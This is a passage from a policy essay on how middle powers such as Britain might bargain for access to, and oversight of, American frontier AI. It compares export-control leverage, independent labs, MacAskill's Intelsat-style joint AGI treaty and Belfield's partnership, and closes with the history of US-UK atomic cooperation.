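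Governments can't withhold researchers as they can machines, because researchers can move abroad. Diplomatic support is easier to offer. Davidson suggests that allies back American foreign policy so that America benefits from keeping them strong. But withdrawing that support could damage an ally's own security, and Washington has more ways to retaliate. Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and help for Ukraine, and says no clever AI policy can solve this wider imbalance.

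### Would a threat to turn to China be believable?

Davidson thinks that middle powers need an alternative supplier of advanced AI and that China is the only one available. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese models with downloadable weights are already good enough for most business tasks, at a fraction of the price of American ones. A British company can use these models without any agreement between the British and Chinese governments. This limits what American labs can charge and softens the effect of being cut off from their models. But the Chinese models don't replace the best American ones in cyberdefence or military planning, where a small difference in ability could matter a great deal.

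A threat to sell China advanced chipmaking machines is much less believable. It would reverse years of export restrictions and could endanger the seller's alliance with the United States. To make the threat credible, a government would need to build close ties with China in advance, and those ties would count against it when American officials decided who could use restricted models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host mentioned a Wired report that the June controls were partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials linked to China. A September briefing published with The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* said that G42 was considering American ownership to protect its chip supply, after years of suspicion over its Chinese ties.

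Allies may benefit more from the possibility of drifting towards China if they never threaten to do so. Phillips-Robins and colleagues already argue that one reason for Washington to lead a coalition is the risk that middle powers will make their own arrangements with Beijing.

### Why the United States might agree

America's best reason to cooperate is that it needs help to stay ahead of China. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres worldwide will need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. The American grid added the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of steady capacity between 2000 and 2023. Gulf states can build quickly, but Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, so sites in Canada, Europe or Australia would reduce the risk of attack. Allied money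 might also matter to Washington if training runs become as expensive as MacAskill projects.

These are good reasons for America to want data centres in allied countries, but it may get them without conceding anything, because companies will build wherever they expect a profit. Commercial parity is the easiest concession, since American firms gain from the extra sales. Officials have stronger reasons to refuse when a model looks dangerous, or when they want to keep its advantages for America. Leicht also doubts that economic incentives can reliably restrain the current administration, which he thinks makes AI policy with little regard for long-term consequences. In June the administration cut allies off mainly because of a domestic cybersecurity worry.

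### The price of an independent lab

If middle powers can't secure access, they could build a lab of their own. Davidson advises against it because catching up looks too hard. Leicht's $500 billion estimate includes much more than chips.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million top-end chips, and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
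| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing capacity until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. The staff figure includes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for each of about seven founders. Leicht thinks the most likely founding members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Spread over four years, the annual cost would be roughly half a per cent of their combined annual output. Reed reports that Leicht expects the total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so an estimate made in June would now be nearer $600 billion. The project would also need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, and the US government could block access to both.

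*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful. It projects that in 2028 the hardware for a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion and a leading training run $6.6 billion. Middle powers could share these costs and pool their data. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 either come from outside the United States and China or work outside them. The blueprint also cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the best models while spending less, and suggests concentrating on research that doesn't depend on matching American scale.

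The blueprint's projections fall well short of what keeping up would require. They cover one cluster and one training run, whereas a lab needs many experiments, failed attempts and replacements. Anthropic's commitments for a single year come to more than three times the projected cost of that cluster. The blueprint projects a training run costing about $1.1 billion, but its notes cite Anthropic's chief executive as expecting runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. The European Union's five planned "Gigafactories" would together hold about 500,000 chips, a sixth of what Leicht thinks necessary, and construction had not begun on any of them by June 2026. The researcher count includes people born elsewhere who now work for American labs, so it is a better guide to how many a project might try to recruit than to how many would come. The blueprint acknowledges that keeping up would probably take significantly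 more investment. Leicht thinks a cheaper method is unlikely to close the gap, since the labs with the most chips would probably find it first.

Writers also disagree about whether a lab that fell short would be worth having. Abecassis and colleagues expect useful by-products, such as skilled staff, better data and more influence over international rules. Leicht thinks a lab that always ran a few months behind would solve the wrong problem, because allies can buy America's best models as long as it keeps selling them, and if it stops, the lab will no longer be able to see what it is supposed to copy. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj warns that Leicht's essay could become a case for doing nothing.

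Leicht's argument is weaker if America keeps selling its models but sometimes interrupts the supply. A government could then keep essential services running on a slightly less capable domestic model, and could bargain more firmly because it had that fallback. But it could get much of the same protection for far less money by running downloadable models in its own data centres.

### Britain's hand

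Britain is a useful test because it has strong researchers and a close alliance with America but is slow to build. The government recently set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance. Callum Coleman and Ed Lawrence, writing for British Progress, want it to concentrate on "leverage", meaning assets that give both the American government and the labs a reason to preserve Britain's access to AI. They want long-term access guaranteed by the end of this parliament. Under their plan, the taskforce would have its own budget and could give orders to ministries that held up data centres. It would also set a target for computing capacity under British control, to keep critical services running if foreign models became unavailable.

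Britain has about 1.8 gigawatts of computing capacity, or 3% of the world total, and much of it doesn't suit AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale*. The institute thinks Britain should concentrate on using AI and leave the training of frontier models to others. A typical British AI data centre takes about 34 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 22 in the UAE. The British wait is ten months longer than Leicht's upper limit for an attractive offer. OpenAI has backed away from a planned British Stargate site, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Even a British developer may build elsewhere. *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale*, from w.media, reports that the British company Nscale will supply Anthropic with about 460 megawatts from West Virginia.

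Coleman and Lawrence cite a Carnegie estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, and attribute most of the gap to slower grid connections. Carnegie's other figures suggest that the delay explains only part of it. For an American site worth about $10 billion, a ten-month delay would cost roughly $500 million, or 5%. Expensive electricity could account for much of the rest. In Carnegie's model, paying twice the American power price costs a site about $441 million. If a British site paid four times the American price, it would lose three times that amount, or about another 13% of its value.

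If this rough calculation is right, faster connections would help but would not be enough to make Britain competitive. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer cheaper power as well as faster approval. Carnegie advises governments not to subsidise electricity for data centres. That advice still makes sense for a country whose main problem is delay, but Britain may have to choose between paying for cheaper power and offering labs something else.

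The government can, however, ration grid connections, which are in short supply. Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid* reports demand for about 50 gigawatts of connections from 140 proposed data centres, while officials forecast a need for at least 6 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030. Many of the proposals are probably speculative, but ministers could still move a project up the queue if the lab using it guaranteed access for British customers. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (October 2026) has headings on electricity bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and security. Labs could promise access alongside commitments on these subjects.

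Coleman and Lawrence see another opening for Britain in verification technology, which they compare to a speed camera. The United States and China would need it to check on each other if they agreed to slow AI development. The AI Security Institute could lead the research, and the government could buy equipment from firms such as Amodo, in Sheffield, and let them test it on critical infrastructure. This fits Chatham House's advice that countries concentrate on one or two niches and take powers to stop foreign buyers acquiring strategic assets. It would also require far less electricity than hosting a lab. But there may never be a slowdown agreement, or China may not trust equipment from a close American ally. Verification is still a promising niche for Britain because it could give the country a part in overseeing AI as well as a better chance of using it.

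A reader of Davidson's essay suggested a more drastic option, in which the British government threatens to take over Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, both still registered in Britain. But Google could move DeepMind's work abroad, and the lab's researchers could resign. The threat would also frighten the investors whom Britain wants to build its data centres.

### Can access lead to oversight?

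A country with guaranteed access may still have no say in how a lab trains a model, what tests the lab runs or whose orders the model follows. Most of the deals above would make middle powers' access more secure without giving them any control. Uppsala University (2026) describes a more ambitious partnership, in which several countries would share the costs of frontier AI, access to it and the key decisions about it. Such a partnership would have to develop its own models, so its members would again face the cost of an independent lab.

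Hosting data centres could give a government some influence over a leading lab. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a state can more easily inspect and regulate a company that has invested on its territory, and they expect host countries to have a substantial say in safety testing. But a site that only runs finished models reveals little about how the lab trains new ones. The host's influence may also weaken with time. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost, and operators replace them every three to six years, so a lab that disliked the host's demands could put its next chips somewhere else.

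Britain would host about 6% of global AI capacity if it reached 6 gigawatts by 2030 and the world total was 100. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that taking even a single-digit share offline could do real harm, if a government could credibly do it. But much of Britain's capacity might be serving its own hospitals and businesses, so the government would be reluctant to switch it off. An access deal can make oversight harder to obtain later, because the country will have more to lose from a quarrel.

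Asking for both in the first contract would be better. For example, Britain could approve a one-gigawatt site in five stages, and grant each new grid connection only if the lab had let the AI Security Institute test its latest models before their release. This would work better than paying the lab in cash instalments, since electricity is harder for labs to find than money. As with any inspection contract, Britain would also need Washington's consent.

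Beyond inspection, Davidson eventually wants middle powers to insist that American superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush them. America could still become much richer than its allies, so it might regard this as a small sacrifice. But to make the promise binding, it would have to give up the power to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the data centres where it runs. Davidson acknowledges that Americans might find this insane, and that outsiders would struggle to verify it.

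Davidson suggests a more realistic first step: allies could ask to see the model specifications of powerful AI systems used by the US government. They could make that request now as part of an access deal. He expects their bargaining power to decline as America pulls ahead, so allies that put off negotiating oversight may have little left to offer in return.

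## How could several governments own and run one AGI project?

A government that buys access or inspection rights still depends on someone else's lab. Joint ownership would go further by giving partner governments votes in the project that builds AGI. Governments have shared a valuable and strategically important technology this way before. Between 1964 and 2001, an international body called Intelsat owned the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project copies much of Intelsat's design.

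### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States could have built the system alone. It led in communications satellites, and no ally could launch one. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to run the American side. COMSAT ordered the first satellite in April 1964, four months before any partner government signed an agreement, and that June it raised about $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but realised they didn't have the technology.

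Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, attributes America's decision to share Intelsat mainly to the Cold War. Two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. They recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite system. A system that served poor countries would spread American influence there, but less so if America simply imposed it. America also needed other countries to host ground stations and agree to reserve radio frequencies.

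American officials also wanted to prevent a private monopoly. In 1960, the telephone company AT&T had announced plans for its own satellites. It preferred lower orbits, in which satellites move across the sky, so its system would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations to track them. AT&T would probably have served the busy routes between America and Europe and neglected poorer countries. Officials preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Intelsat adopted these. MacAskill and Hadshar infer that a joint project can influence which version of a technology gets built, and suggest that a joint AGI project could likewise favour safe and beneficial applications.

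### How investment became votes

Within a month of creating COMSAT, the US government decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, because it expected them to demand one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on inviting Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

The result was a temporary agreement, whose text appears in HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member owned a share of the satellites in proportion to its contribution to their cost, and had the same share of the votes. Estimates of international telephone traffic determined the initial shares. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1%, but that would not have guaranteed the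 permanent majority they describe.)

The governing committee tried to act unanimously, and usually did. If it couldn't, a simple majority settled most questions, so the United States could win alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and major contracts, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. But if the committee hadn't agreed after 60 days on the satellite type, or on certain budgets, contracts and launches, the 12.5-point requirement fell to 8.5. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan could then outvote all of Europe, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

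New members could together hold no more than 17%, and every existing share shrank in proportion to make room for them. The lowest the American share could fall was therefore:

61% × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6%

This protected America's majority, but the same dilution would have cut the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan to about 7.1%. America would then have needed at least one more supporter, even after 60 days.

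### How the American share fell

The partners agreed quickly because they put off the hardest questions. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted American control for a few years in return for a promise to renegotiate. The Americans cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite. The temporary agreement set a target of January 1970 for permanent terms but stayed in force until those terms replaced it, so the United States lost nothing from delay. The permanent terms took effect three years late, in February 1973.

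The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) contains those terms. It tied each member's investment to its actual use of the satellites, and prevented any member of the board from casting more than 40% of the votes. If the board wasn't unanimous, an important decision needed the support of either at least four members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three members, however few votes they had. The United States could usually block the first kind of majority alone, but it needed three allies on a board of about 20 to block the second. A separate assembly gave every country one vote, but it mostly dealt with general policy. COMSAT gave up its role as manager by 1979.

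The American share kept falling as other countries used the satellites more. It was 19% by 1996, when Intelsat had 139 member countries, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. GAO found that some of Intelsat's owners thought it made decisions too slowly to keep up with new technology. Fibre-optic cables had taken much of its telephone traffic, and private satellite companies, which the United States had authorised in 1984, were competing for the rest. A U.S. Senate report argued that no competitor in this market should keep the privileges of an intergovernmental body. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

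Before that, it had done most of what its founders wanted. It covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. In a booklet for its fifteenth anniversary, COMSAT (1978) reported that the price of a call from New York to London had fallen from $12 to $5 or less. COMSAT was not a neutral source, but the growth in membership also suggests that countries found the service worth having.

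### What carries over to AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude from Intelsat that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that both the leader and its allies can do better than if the leader acts alone. They also see value in Intelsat's small founding group, temporary terms, votes weighted by investment, and larger majorities for important decisions. They don't claim that a joint AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

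They also discuss several ways in which AGI differs from Intelsat. AGI would cost far more. Intelsat's first budget was $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money, while MacAskill projects that a single training run will cost $1 trillion, 500 times as much. The gains could also be larger, so allies might accept a small share. In the 1960s the US government had a monopoly on launches and had paid for much of the research, so it could decide who would build the system. Today private labs worth trillions of dollars own the AI technology.

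Military use is a harder problem. Armed forces built their own satellite systems for secret messages and left Intelsat to carry ordinary traffic. Military and civilian uses of AGI would be difficult to separate, because a model that can run a company's computer systems can probably also help attack someone else's. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data, which the United States is unlikely to offer for AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full technical access to a few trusted founders and less to later members.

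The United States also depends more on its allies than it did in 1964, because it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its chips. That should get the allies better terms, but it gives them a reason to hold out for more. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first Intelsat talks went quickly partly because Europe's position was weak.

Renegotiation looks like the hardest part of the Intelsat model to copy for AGI. Europe could wait for better terms because its bargaining position was improving, whereas America's allies would probably lose bargaining power over AGI as time passed. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States might then refuse to give up later influence in exchange for early control. MacAskill's draft treaty sets a deadline for permanent terms but doesn't say what happens if the members miss it. If the temporary terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the country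 they favoured could keep them by never agreeing to new ones.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

In January 2026 MacAskill published a plan for what he calls "Intelsat for AGI", which would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which already share secrets: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Ideally, America's allies would form a coalition first and then negotiate with Washington together, as the Europeans did over satellites.

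Any other country, or any company worth more than $1 trillion, could join later by buying a stake. China would be welcome on these terms, but Forethought assumes the United States would reject it as a founder. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it wouldn't be a founder either, because its presence might deter China from joining. Taiwan could instead invest under the name Chinese Taipei, which it already uses at the World Trade Organization.

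The project would pay one or more existing labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI, and would own the resulting models. Intelsat similarly bought its satellites from private manufacturers. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founders would have kill switches for the data centres and would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, to make it harder for the United States to seize the project.

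Members would also have to stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, the project could approve training runs above the limit of 10²⁷ computing operations, so the rule is more like a licence than the ban described in the plan's summary. Belfield estimates that this limit is 50 times the computation used to train GPT-4, but only a two-hundredth of what the largest training run could use by 2030. If the project never raised the limit, it would soon be licensing fairly ordinary models.

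Countries that didn't join but stayed in good standing would still get their share of the profits, and they could pay for online access to certain models and trade freely in AI products. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. Only members could buy the best chips, so even a country satisfied with online access would have a reason to join. These incentives would be strongest for countries with no chip industry and weakest for China, whose cooperation matters most.

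### Who would win a vote?

The United States would hold 52% of the project's equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The draft reserves another 10% for countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to new members, including companies.

Suppose the project costs $1 trillion and the reserve is free to the countries that receive it. The investors would then pay the full cost for 90% of the equity. The United States would pay about $578 billion, the eight allies that co-found the project a combined $167 billion, and later buyers $256 billion. The eight allies would spend a third of what Leicht thinks an independent lab would cost and get a minority stake in the leading project.

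A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any of them. These decisions include the choice of lab, limits on the model specification, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whether a country is in good standing, and changes to the treaty itself.

With 52%, it might appear to need almost all of the other founders' 15% to pass a major decision. But companies have no votes, and nobody can vote with shares that the project hasn't sold. If countries outside the founding group hold v points of voting equity, the American share of the votes is:

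52 / (67 + v)

This is more than two-thirds whenever v is below 11. The draft doesn't make clear whether the 10% reserve carries votes, so several results are possible.

| Who can vote | Voting equity | American share of votes | Can the United States pass major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and the reserve, with companies buying the other 23% | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
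| Founders and governments that buy all 23%, without the reserve | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Founders, the reserve and governments that buy all 23% | 100 | 52% | No |

The first row probably describes the project's early years, before it has sold many shares. The project would also choose a lab and write its first model specification during those years. Under the draft treaty, the United States could make both decisions without any ally's support, and could amend the treaty before new members had bought enough votes to block the amendment.

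MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a second requirement that would prevent this. Two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine) would also have to agree to each major decision. The United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. Even if the Five Eyes countries voted together, they would need at least one of the four chip producers. But the draft treaty doesn't include this requirement. If governments ever used the draft, adding it would be the most important change they could make.

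Counting founders equally would also protect the smaller ones. If the eight allies divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2% of the project and the Netherlands just under 1%. The plan gives board seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, so the Netherlands, the only country that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, might not get one. It could still block a decision by joining three other founders.

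The six-of-nine rule wouldn't cover everything the allies care about, because the list of major decisions doesn't include starting or pausing a larger training run. But a responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards a lab needs before it builds more capable models, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders could write conditions for a pause into that policy. Without them, the United States could decide by itself whether to pause.

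### Belfield's partnership

Belfield's American-led partnership would give allies less formal power and ask them to commit more gradually. He considers several voting systems, including one vote per country and a mix of equal and investment-based votes. He thinks the United States would probably reject them all because it could face deadlock or be outvoted. It would instead make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object or leave.

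Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies including Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. The allies belonged to three tiers, which reflected how much each paid, how much technology it received and when it would get its aircraft. Belfield puts the initial cost at $400 billion, comparable to that of the AI cluster he has in mind, and admits that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

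The partnership would develop in five phases:

1. The governments agree on funding, sites and private partners. They order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other buyers have already claimed the current one.
2. They build a cluster and train one frontier model, with thorough testing throughout. Members use the model online, or licensed companies in each country receive the weights. Belfield compares this to a central plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations.
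3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat it with each new generation of chips, every one to two years. CERN similarly built larger accelerators one at a time.
4. Private and national projects join the partnership. Belfield would not ban outside training. Chip companies would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to it, while others bought older chips.
5. The members reach agreements with rivals such as China, which would remain outside but might be able to inspect the partnership's work.

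Belfield's plan is easier to start than MacAskill's because each government can see what it has received before it pays for the next cluster. It also avoids asking legislatures to ban profitable research. But the allies' influence comes mainly from the threat to leave, which weakens as the partnership succeeds. In the pilot phase, an ally that left would take its money with it and could support another lab. By the fourth phase, there might be no other frontier lab to support.

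| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | MacAskill's plan | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, never below 50.6% | At most 40% on the board | 52% of equity, more if companies buy shares | No formal votes |
| Ordinary decisions | America alone | Simple majority of board members on procedure | America alone | America alone |
| Major decisions | America plus 12.5 points, sometimes 8.5 | Two-thirds of votes and at least four board members, or all but three board members | Two-thirds of votes, perhaps with six of nine founders | America, after consulting allies |
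| Who does the technical work | COMSAT as manager, with private contractors | Intelsat as manager from 1979, with private contractors | One or more existing labs | Existing companies in partnership with governments |

Belfield ranks his partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, and he doesn't expect them to settle the debate. The low feasibility ranking matters a lot because the partnership's other advantages depend on governments forming it.

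### Would it speed AI up?

MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would put the project clearly ahead of its competitors and make it attractive to the labs, but it would also make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Belfield's figures imply that the computation used in the largest training runs would grow about 3.2-fold a year between GPT-4 and 2030. At that rate, a run three times larger would arrive about one year early, and one ten times larger about two years early.

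MacAskill accepts that the project would accelerate AI, and says he would "gladly trade earlier-AGI for the developers having more control". With a long lead, the project could stop for several months at the most dangerous point. He expects that by then AI systems could do much of the safety research, so a month of delay would achieve more than it would today.

This is a reasonable trade if the project does pause. But the acceleration is certain and comes first, and the pause depends on a later decision that the draft leaves mostly to the United States. A larger training run might also lead China to spend more, which would shorten the lead that was supposed to allow a pause. The founders could reduce this risk by agreeing on the conditions for a pause before paying for the first large run.

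### Most of the world would have little say

The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. He accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate, but it would also have to concede more to authoritarian governments. He tries to make the arrangement fairer through the reserve of shares, the promise not to violate other countries' sovereignty and the chance to buy in later.

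Buying shares would give other governments little power. Even if China bought every share on sale and the reserve had no votes, China would have only about 26% of the votes, too few to block a major decision. It would pay a quarter of the cost of a project that the United States controlled, and would have to stop its own frontier training. China would probably accept this only if it expected to lose the race anyway. India, Brazil and France would face a milder version of the same problem.

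One reader of the plan described it as a permanent dictatorship by the Five Eyes. That description is too strong if the treaty includes the six-of-nine rule, because the five countries couldn't make a major decision alone. Without the rule, the United States might be able to make those decisions without the other four, so the description arguably understates the problem.

### One project instead of several

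A successful project would have a monopoly on AGI, which MacAskill considers one of its main benefits. Without competitors, it could go more slowly, guard its weights more easily and refuse to build the most dangerous applications. But anyone who took control of it would face no rival lab. Belfield accepts that his partnership would reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one, leaving less variety and experimentation.

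MacAskill relies on the members of a democratic coalition to restrain each other, and adds that few democratic leaders want to rule without limits. How well this restraint works depends on the voting rules, as a rough calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose each founder's leader independently has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the project. The risk would be 10% if the United States could act alone, but about 1 in 23,000 if it also needed five willing allies.

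The real difference would be much smaller, because leaders influence each other, an American president could pressure reluctant allies, and the project could do a lot of harm through ordinary decisions that don't need allied consent. Still, giving allies a real veto could make a monopoly much safer, while giving them a share of the profits would make it hardly any safer.

MacAskill is less sure how a joint project compares with well-regulated private labs, and concentration of power is one of his main hesitations. In an online discussion, another reader replied that private development carries the same danger, because one company might pull far ahead of the rest. Even if several companies stayed close, their chief executives might have more in common with each other than nine national leaders would. This weakens the case for private labs, but a government can regulate a company from outside,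 while it would be a part-owner of the joint project.

A project also needs protection from its own managers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Its proposed safeguards include a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a new training run, emergency pauses that either staff or leaders can trigger, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Staff could also raise formal objections anonymously through a representative.

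Most of these ideas would suit a joint project, but they would have to serve nine governments. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, urgent warnings would go to the project's board and to officials in the US executive branch. A joint project would have to send these warnings to every founding government at the same time, or the allies might learn about a dangerous model only after the US government had decided how to respond.

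### Slow committees and leaky members

Bureaucracy is another of MacAskill's main worries. A slow project might fall behind its competitors, and an incompetent one might lose control of its AI. To address this, he would start with a small group and let the United States make most decisions.

Intelsat's first satellite reached orbit in April 1965, eight months after the members signed the agreement. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the committee worked, because COMSAT had ordered the satellite before they signed. The permanent terms took effect about four years after the first conference to negotiate them. The 60-day wait on disputed decisions was tolerable for satellites, but in an intelligence explosion two months could be most of the project's lead. A shorter deadline would help, though the founders would want the project to stay paused if they couldn't agree in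 time.

Having more members also means more people could leak secrets. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader suggested that the spread of dangerous technology might by itself make a joint project undesirable. The reply was that the project could limit its membership, require strong security from its contractors and share less information than Intelsat did. Member countries would also have less reason to develop their own frontier models and publish the weights. Some spread might even be good, because it would prevent one group from holding all the power.

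Belfield notes that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with these allies. But he expects the strictest security to require background checks, travel restrictions and windowless offices, which many AI researchers would dislike. An American-only project would need the same measures to protect AGI from foreign spies, so sharing the project with allies is not the main reason for them.

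MacAskill tentatively thinks a joint project is the best feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence, but he is more hesitant than when he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that software improvements alone would produce a fairly modest intelligence explosion, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. Both would make a monopoly less necessary. He has set the work aside, but he still thinks someone should develop the best version of the plan in detail, in case a crisis suddenly makes governments want a joint project.

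## What happens when the host government changes its mind?

A vote in a joint project, or a contract with a lab, is useful only while the host government respects it. Hosts have gone back on such arrangements. After the Second World War, the United States stopped sharing nuclear information with Britain, which had helped it build the atomic bomb. Iran lent money for a French uranium enrichment plant but never received the uranium. In 2026, Britain lost access to American AI twice within three months, first as a customer and then as a safety tester.

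These four cases are useful for learning how a partner loses what it bargained for and what it can do afterwards. They can't show how often hosts break their promises, because the partner lost something in all of them. The United States did keep its promise to renegotiate Intelsat.

### Britain's share of the atomic bomb

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in research on the atomic bomb. In March 1940 two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235, when most scientists had assumed tons. By July 1941 a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. Its findings helped persuade President Roosevelt to expand the American programme, and that October he suggested to Churchill that the two countries might run the work jointly.

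Churchill took two months to reply. British officials had doubts about American security, and the two programmes stayed separate. This was a serious mistake. The US Army was soon spending sums that Britain couldn't match in wartime. By early 1943 the Americans needed British help much less and had restricted what they shared, so Britain had to ask for the partnership it had passed up.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) that August. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that neither would use it against anyone else or give third parties information about it without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same subjects would share everything, but information about large plants would be shared under ad hoc arrangements. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and settle disputes about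 the agreement's meaning. In return, Britain pooled its research with America's and let the president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. British scientists moved to the American laboratories, and four of them led groups at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed.

The agreement has no end date and no penalty for a side that stops cooperating. Its stated purpose was to finish the bomb quickly for safety in "the present War", so an American official could reasonably argue in September 1945 that this had been achieved. Roosevelt and Churchill had tried to close this gap a year earlier. Under *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for atomic work, full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", which on paper let Britain veto the end of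 the partnership.

Roosevelt died seven months later, and few of his advisers had known about the deal. When a British representative raised it in June 1945, the Americans couldn't find their copy, apparently because somebody had taken "tube alloys" for naval equipment and misfiled the document. Britain sent a photocopy, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, questioned whether it was genuine.

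The agreement also restricted Britain's dealings with other countries. In 1944 American officials learned that Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France in exchange for use of French patents. They objected that this broke the rule on third parties, and Britain went back on its promise. A middle power that joins an American AI project might likewise have to choose between the project and its other partners.

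### How the sharing ended

In November 1945 President Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what the phrase meant, as the State Department adviser Arneson describes in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its programme during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it build reactors. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him he was promising to help Britain build a plutonium plant.

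Attlee had a fair complaint, but Truman's reading had some support. British and American officials had drawn up a longer memorandum at the same time, and it limited full cooperation to basic scientific research. The Americans also worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They added that the new UN Charter might require them to register a revised agreement publicly, just as the UN was starting to discuss international control of the bomb.

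Congress then ended most of the cooperation without knowing what the president had promised. On 1 August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which barred officials from giving "restricted data" to any foreign country. The congressional committee responsible for atomic energy first heard a summary of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947. By then, the exposure of a Soviet spy ring had made sharing politically very difficult, particularly because one of the spies, Alan Nunn May, was a British physicist who had worked on the joint project. British scientists still in America lost access to papers they had written only days before.

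### Giving up the right of consent

Britain still had the right to refuse consent to the use of the bomb, and it had uranium. Both mattered to Washington. Since July 1946 the two countries had divided new ore equally. Britain did not yet need much of its half and had accumulated about 3,200 tons, while the American programme was running short.

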